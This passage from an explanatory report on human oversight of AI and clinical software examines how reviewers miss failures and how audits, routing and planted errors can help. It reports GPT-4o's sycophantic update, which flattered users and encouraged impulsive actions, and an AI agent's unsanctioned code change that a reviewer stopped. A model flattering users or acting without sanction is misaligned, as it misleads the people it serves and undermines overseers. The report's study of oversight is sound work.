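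The calculator also stayed active after the fault was discovered. Management in Practice reports that the regulator received TPP's warning on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. The regulator then had the calculator disabled and, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, planned to investigate whether the tool had stayed active for too long.

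### Missing invitations for breast screening

In May 2018, England's health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that since 2009 about 450,000 women had not received their final invitation to breast screening, and that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. Officials had advised ministers that the cause was an algorithm that assigned women to AgeX, a trial of screening at younger and older ages. Postelnicu reports in *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds* that an independent review later found this advice incorrect. The review also put the number of women affected at about 5,000, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. review finds only 5K women missed breast screening*.

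Most of the supposed failure to invite women for breast screening came from a change to a written specification. In 2013, a new version changed the stated age for a woman's last invitation, but the screening units carried on as before. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that nobody had checked whether the software was designed to deliver the new specification. When officials later compared the invitations with the specification, they counted as missed a very large number of women whom the programme had never intended to invite. Confusion about the cause persisted while officials were investigating and announcing the incident, according to the review.

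There was also a real software fault, but it was smaller and more recent. The University of Oxford, which runs the trial, says that software introduced in July 2016 failed to keep certain 70-year-olds out of the trial. Some of them entered it until January 2018, and half of those would get no further invitation.

Probably no one could have noticed this from a single case. A woman who doesn't receive a letter may not know that she was due one, and a screening clinic sees only the women who come. Officials found the gap when they counted the ages at which women had received invitations. Counting was the right method, but they could identify missing invitations only by comparing the counts with what they expected, and their expectation was wrong. The result was a false alarm that frightened many thousands of women.

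### A language model that flattered its users

People who use a language model read its whole output, which gives them more to judge than a risk score does. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

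Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations of its behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who received it early seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and released the update.

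The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The early test with users was a poor safeguard because it shared a weakness with the training. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the problem. The company also used such ratings to decide whether users liked the new version, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn that training AI agents on users' approval could make errors harder to see.

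OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its testers, and in this case it was plainly right. It is less clear how far to trust testers' hunches in general. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence that a particular update is bad. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, so it had little basis for estimating how often a hunch is right.

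### Three bugs behind worse answers from Claude

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models; the models had not changed.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this much worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The third began at about the same time and sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

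Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still pass a test. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had run into trouble.

Users noticed first, but their reports were hard to interpret. Anthropic couldn't initially tell the complaints from normal variation, and it opened an investigation only in late August. If a service gets 1,000 complaints on an average day and the number usually varies by about 100, another 50 will not stand out. The routing fault also tended to send a person's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so some people had one bad answer after another while others had none. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with the change it had made that day.

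The stray foreign characters lasted eight days before Anthropic reversed the change that caused them, while the routing fault lasted 30 days before the first fix. That fits the idea that strange outputs are easier to catch, but the two cases aren't independent, because complaints about the routing fault probably helped start the investigation that uncovered the characters. Anthropic has since added an automatic test for unexpected characters. It marked the episode as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

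A reviewer can also stop a single bad action before it takes effect. In 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report, a human reviewer stopped an AI agent's unsanctioned code change.

### Visible and silent failures

| System | What broke | How long it lasted | Who noticed | From what sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid reminder | A drug's code changed | 39 months | A researcher, by chance | No reminder in a demonstration |
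| Lead reminder | Stray conditions in a rule | 850 days | Researchers, afterwards | A gap in a graph |
| All reminders in Boston | A software upgrade | A few days | Many users | A flood of absurd reminders |
| Antiplatelet reminder in Boston | A drug-classification service | 19 days | Users | Advice to prescribe what patients already took |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | Misread codes | Up to seven years | The supplier | Errors in the code mapping |
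| Breast screening | Software for a trial | 18 months | Officials | A count of invitations |
| GPT-4o | Retraining | About four days | Some testers, then users | Flattery |
| Claude's routing fault | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Users | Worse answers |

The two hospitals provide the fairest test of whether people report extra outputs more readily than missing ones, because the researchers searched for faults of every kind. Users reported two of the three faults that added alerts and, as far as the records show, none of the five that removed them. With only eight faults, this difference could be due to chance. If users had reported two of the eight at random, both would have been faults that added alerts about 11% of the time.

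The pattern is more believable because the Michigan nurses whose complaints led their hospital to pause its sepsis alerts were also reacting to a flood of alerts. It also makes sense because doctors can see an absurd reminder, but they notice a missing one only if they remember that the patient should have had it. Doctors who remember that hardly need the reminder, so the patients who lose out are those whose doctors were relying on it.

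The language models are a partial exception. Most of the bad answers from GPT-4o and Claude were not bizarre, yet users still noticed within days or weeks. Someone who asks for code can often tell at once whether it works, whereas a general practitioner has to wait ten years to learn whether a risk score was right. The number of users also matters. If one affected person in 1,000 complains, a fault that affects 50 doctors will probably produce no complaints, but one that affects a million people will produce about 1,000.

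### Failures missing from the record

These accounts include only failures that someone noticed, so they can't show what share of failures people catch. The durations in the table are misleading for the same reason. The longest is seven years, for QRISK2, but the table can't include similar faults that are still running unnoticed.

The record probably also leaves out many successes of automated monitoring. Companies are most likely to publish an explanation after customers have complained. If a program catches a fault at night and an engineer repairs it by morning, the company may have nothing to explain. The two accounts from AI companies could therefore make users seem better at catching faults, relative to automated monitors, than they usually are.

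A systematic search avoids part of this problem. In Boston and Oregon, researchers examined the history of every alert, whether or not anyone had complained. Apart from the thyroid reminder, their graphs show seven faults, and users had reported two of them. But a graph of alert counts can reveal only faults that change the counts. Both searches would have missed a calculator that returns 9% when it should return 12%, and no user would have had a reason to complain about it.

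## How review can be arranged to catch more failures

Many of the people who missed failures had little chance of finding them. General practitioners using QRISK2 saw a plausible score and had nothing to compare it with. When doctors in Boston noticed faults, their complaints often did not reach anyone who could fix them. An organisation can change arrangements like these without hiring better reviewers, but the change will help only if the arrangements caused the misses.

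Telling people to be more careful has a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, and it also raised false alarms. Effort can still help, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports some success with motivation.

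Changing the question worked better. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect vanished when experimenters asked people to pick the item most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was there. The effect returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. This suggests that people can often find a rare target and then dismiss it.

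Some reviewers catch more errors than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the right ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Workers caught 82% of the figures with spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count.

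### Sending unusual cases to a person

In routing, a program chooses which cases a person handles. It scores each new case by how unusual it is compared with the training data. Cases that score above a threshold go to a person, and the model decides the rest.

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) adds a second step for the cases that look familiar. A router, a model trained on past decisions, predicts whether a person or the algorithm will do better on each one. The router was trained on the same limited data as the algorithm, so it is also unreliable on unusual cases, which the program has to remove first. The person or algorithm that receives a case decides it alone. People never see the algorithm's answer, so it can't sway them, and the result depends on how well they decide without help.

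In one test, Gao and colleagues trained an algorithm on handwritten digits and then gave it digits photographed in the street. They scored each arrangement by rewarding correct answers and subtracting a small amount for each case a person handled. The algorithm alone scored 14% of what people alone scored, and a system that routed cases between the two scored 46%. When the researchers added a check for unusual cases, the system matched people alone by sending them every case. However, the researchers had simulated the people and assumed that the shift wouldn't affect them, which is what defenders and sceptics of review dispute. In another test, which used real workers' labels of scientific text, the best setting again sent every case to people.

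Sending every case to people amounts to switching the model off, which is a sensible response to a severe shift but requires enough staff. Gao and colleagues also tuned the threshold on results from after the shift, so a hospital would have to wait for some outcomes before it could do the same. Routing looked more useful on a synthetic dataset in which people did worse than the algorithm even after the largest shift. There, the full system earned about 17% more than the algorithm alone by dividing cases between people and the algorithm.

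Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a day, of which 100 are unusual, and a program flags unusual cases for human review. The program detects 80% of the unusual cases and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Reviewers therefore receive 80 unusual cases and 495 ordinary ones, and never see the other 20 unusual cases. At three minutes per case, the review takes about 29 hours, or a day's work for about four people.

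The false alarms can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the model is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones, and people working alone are right on 80% of both. People will get 24 more of the unusual cases right than the model would, but about 50 fewer of the ordinary ones. The gains and losses would balance if the false-alarm rate fell to about 2.4%, or if an error on an unusual case did about twice as much harm as an error on an ordinary one.

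One kind of shift might make 6,000 of the day's cases unusual. Another, concept drift, leaves the inputs looking the same as before.

| | Normal day | Large visible shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that are unusual | 100 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Cases sent to people | 575 | 5,000 | 575 |
| Unusual cases that nobody sees | 20 | 1,200 | 20 |
| Hours of review | 29 | 250 | 29 |

The visible shift sends reviewers far more cases than they can handle. Four people would have about 20 seconds per case, or would leave nearly nine cases in ten waiting. But the increase is also a warning sign, and managers can decide beforehand to stop using the model if the number of routed cases triples. Concept drift gives no such warning because the reviewers' workload stays the same. If the model's accuracy on ordinary-looking cases falls from 90% to 70%, it makes nearly 1,900 more errors a day on cases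 that no person sees.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Airports use fake threats to keep baggage screeners alert. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fake. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise rarely get. The software also measures the share of fake threats each screener finds, which is equivalent to a correction rate.

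Planted targets can help people find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment in which students looked for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T and gave feedback on those. False alarms stayed very low. In another experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at items resembling the planted target, but didn't inspect more items.

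An organisation can plant only errors that someone has thought of, and practice on those may do little to help reviewers catch new kinds of failure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a baggage-search task in which frequently planting one tool helped people find a different, rare tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags didn't help them find a rare gun.

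Chen and Howe also tested whether planted targets are worth the reviewers' time. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe compared a laboratory version of this system with one in which a single person read each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, people working with planted targets found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from harmless shapes was about the same. The researchers advised against trying the method in a clinic, although each experiment had only 14 first readers and could have missed a modest gain.

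A lower threshold for reporting errors can still be useful when missed errors do serious harm. In the earlier signal-detection example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 caught 10 of 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and overrode five correct ones. To raise the share of errors from 1% to 10%, an organisation would have to plant 1,000 more errors. A reviewer who adjusted fully to the new rate would catch about 46 of the real errors and override about 180 correct outputs. That is an improvement if a missed error does at least five times as much harm as a needless override. The organisation would also have to keep planting errors, because Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials.

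### What planted errors measure

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners typically find 80% to 90% of planted threats. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

These figures probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 planted images from an airport where the detection rate was 88%. About 34% of the images looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. If screeners found 98% of the unrealistic threats, they must have found about 83% of the realistic ones. Images of loose items in trays looked unrealistic much more often (65%) than images of bags (8%).

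Unrealistic images also let screeners score well by looking for signs of a fake instead of looking for threats. A reviewer who rejects everything will find every planted error, so managers have to count false alarms too. They also need many results per person, because with 20 planted images, a screener whose true detection rate is 88% could easily score anywhere from 75% to 100% by chance. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large, representative library of threats.

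Planting errors can show which step of a review fails. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. They also rarely revised their own ratings, so an expert could recognise a problem without acting on it, which training people to spot errors would not fix.

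Software can also build the tests into ordinary work. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) added attention checks to a tool that suggests code to students. Students did worse on the checks if they accepted more suggestions and better if they looked at suggestions for longer. A company might use quick acceptance as a warning sign, though someone may also accept quickly because the suggestions were easy.

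### Auditing a random sample

An organisation can't tell how accurate its model is from the approval rate, even if it reviews every output. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of those errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct outputs, so they approve 95.1% of outputs. Then the model gets worse and makes 2,000 errors, and the reviewers become less careful and correct only 20% of them. They now approve 95.2% of outputs. An organisation relying on the approval rate would think the model had slightly improved, although its errors had doubled.

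An audit avoids this by drawing cases at random from everything the model handled, including cases no reviewer saw, and having someone decide each one without seeing the model's output. The auditor then compares the two answers. With 400 cases, an estimate of 90% accuracy is accurate to within about three percentage points. At three minutes per case, the audit takes 20 hours, which is less than one day's routing in the earlier example. It would also catch the concept drift that the routing program missed.

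The second precaution matters because people who have seen the same suggestion tend to make the same mistakes. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between such reviewers can make their work look better than it is. If each reviewer catches 31% of a type of error, two of them will both approve a wrong figure about 48% of the time, even if neither knows what the other decided. A check based on their agreement would count those cases as correct. Asking reviewers to judge before they see the output gives less protection, because they may still abandon a correct answer once they see it.

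Auditors don't have to be perfect to detect a decline in a model's accuracy. Suppose an auditor is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with errors independent of the model's. When the model is right 90% of the time, the two will agree on 86% of cases. When its accuracy falls to 80%, they will agree on 77%, so the decline is still easy to see.

A random sample will often miss a rare fault. Auditors can improve their chances of finding one by sampling more of the cases that a program flags as unusual, then giving those cases less weight when they estimate overall accuracy. They also need cases that a careful person can judge correctly, such as an X-ray that an auditor can re-read. Re-reading a loan application won't show whether the applicant will repay, so for predictions like that, auditors have to wait for the outcome.

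### Where people go wrong when they check code

People who oversee AI agents often have to devise their own checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people do this as each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

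In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a customer owed, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example, testing a cancelled charge or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal it.

The researchers traced how far people got in the 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect:

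| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 28, two of them by another route |

Most people were active, and the most common failure was using checks that were too general to reveal the defect. People also usually didn't know they had failed, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the attempts that left the defect in place.

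After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. About 92% did extra checking in each round, but the share who tested something specific to the task rose from 50% to 63%, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. The evidence for better interpretation is stronger, because the rise in specific tests could be due to chance. In the first round, people recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 attempts that produced revealing evidence, compared with 19 of 20 in the second.

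Skill also helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. But the differences between tasks were larger, from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest. People spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect, though some of that time must have been spent fixing it.

These results suggest giving reviewers a list of what the automatic checks leave untested, instead of telling them to check more. Dissanayake and colleagues propose this but didn't test it. The nearest evidence is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which reports experiments with 225 people on spotting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds. The researchers told some participants which kinds of case the AI often got wrong. This could make people more accurate, both because they corrected those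 cases and because they relied on the AI more elsewhere. The benefit depended on whether people could work out the right answer once they knew that the AI was probably wrong. Like the warnings about outliers, such descriptions give reviewers information they rarely discover for themselves, but developers can describe only failures they have already found.

### Information, time, authority and a route to report

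Gaube and colleagues treat front-line reviewers as one part of a larger arrangement that also includes developers, who watch for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance officers, who enforce rules and contracts. Each group can pass on problems it can't solve. The remedies fit this division fairly well, because routing and planted errors concern the front line, while audits give developers figures that no front-line reviewer could produce.

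Reviewers need the information while they can still act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that signs of trouble may arrive late or be scattered across several systems. For example, to explain a strange score, a reviewer might need to notice a blood result missing from one screen and a software update recorded on another. Gaube and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers feedback on past outcomes, which most of the doctors and nurses in the earlier cases didn't have.

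How long reviewers spend on each output depends partly on incentives. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Making rejection take extra work can also encourage people to accept outputs. Beck and colleagues asked half of their workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those workers missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid missed errors could let reviewers flag an output with one click and have someone else find the right answer.

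Overseers can use their authority more easily if the organisation has agreed on the response beforehand. Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions fixed by policy from those that overseers must work out on the spot. With a fixed rule for pausing a model, a nurse doesn't have to persuade a committee in the middle of a crisis. Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. They also applied it to three other fields, including air traffic control, but didn't measure whether it reduced errors in any of the four.

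### Whether the gains last

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from short experiments with far more errors than reviewers normally see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. A third of the coding tasks had silent defects, and one participant said they suspected "a trap" after the first round. Someone who expects a trap will check more carefully than someone who has used a reliable agent for months.

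The coding experiment also offers weak evidence that alertness fades quickly. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the drop fits the evidence that the effect of a burst of frequent targets soon wears off.

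A high detection rate for planted threats doesn't show that screeners have become better at finding real ones, even at airports, which have used planted threats for years and so should offer the best evidence of lasting gains. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners, while screeners at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied found 88% of planted threats. These figures are hard to reconcile, but they come from different tests, and the airports may differ too. A fairer comparison would be to vary how many threats the software plants for different screeners, then send undercover inspectors through with hidden weapons.
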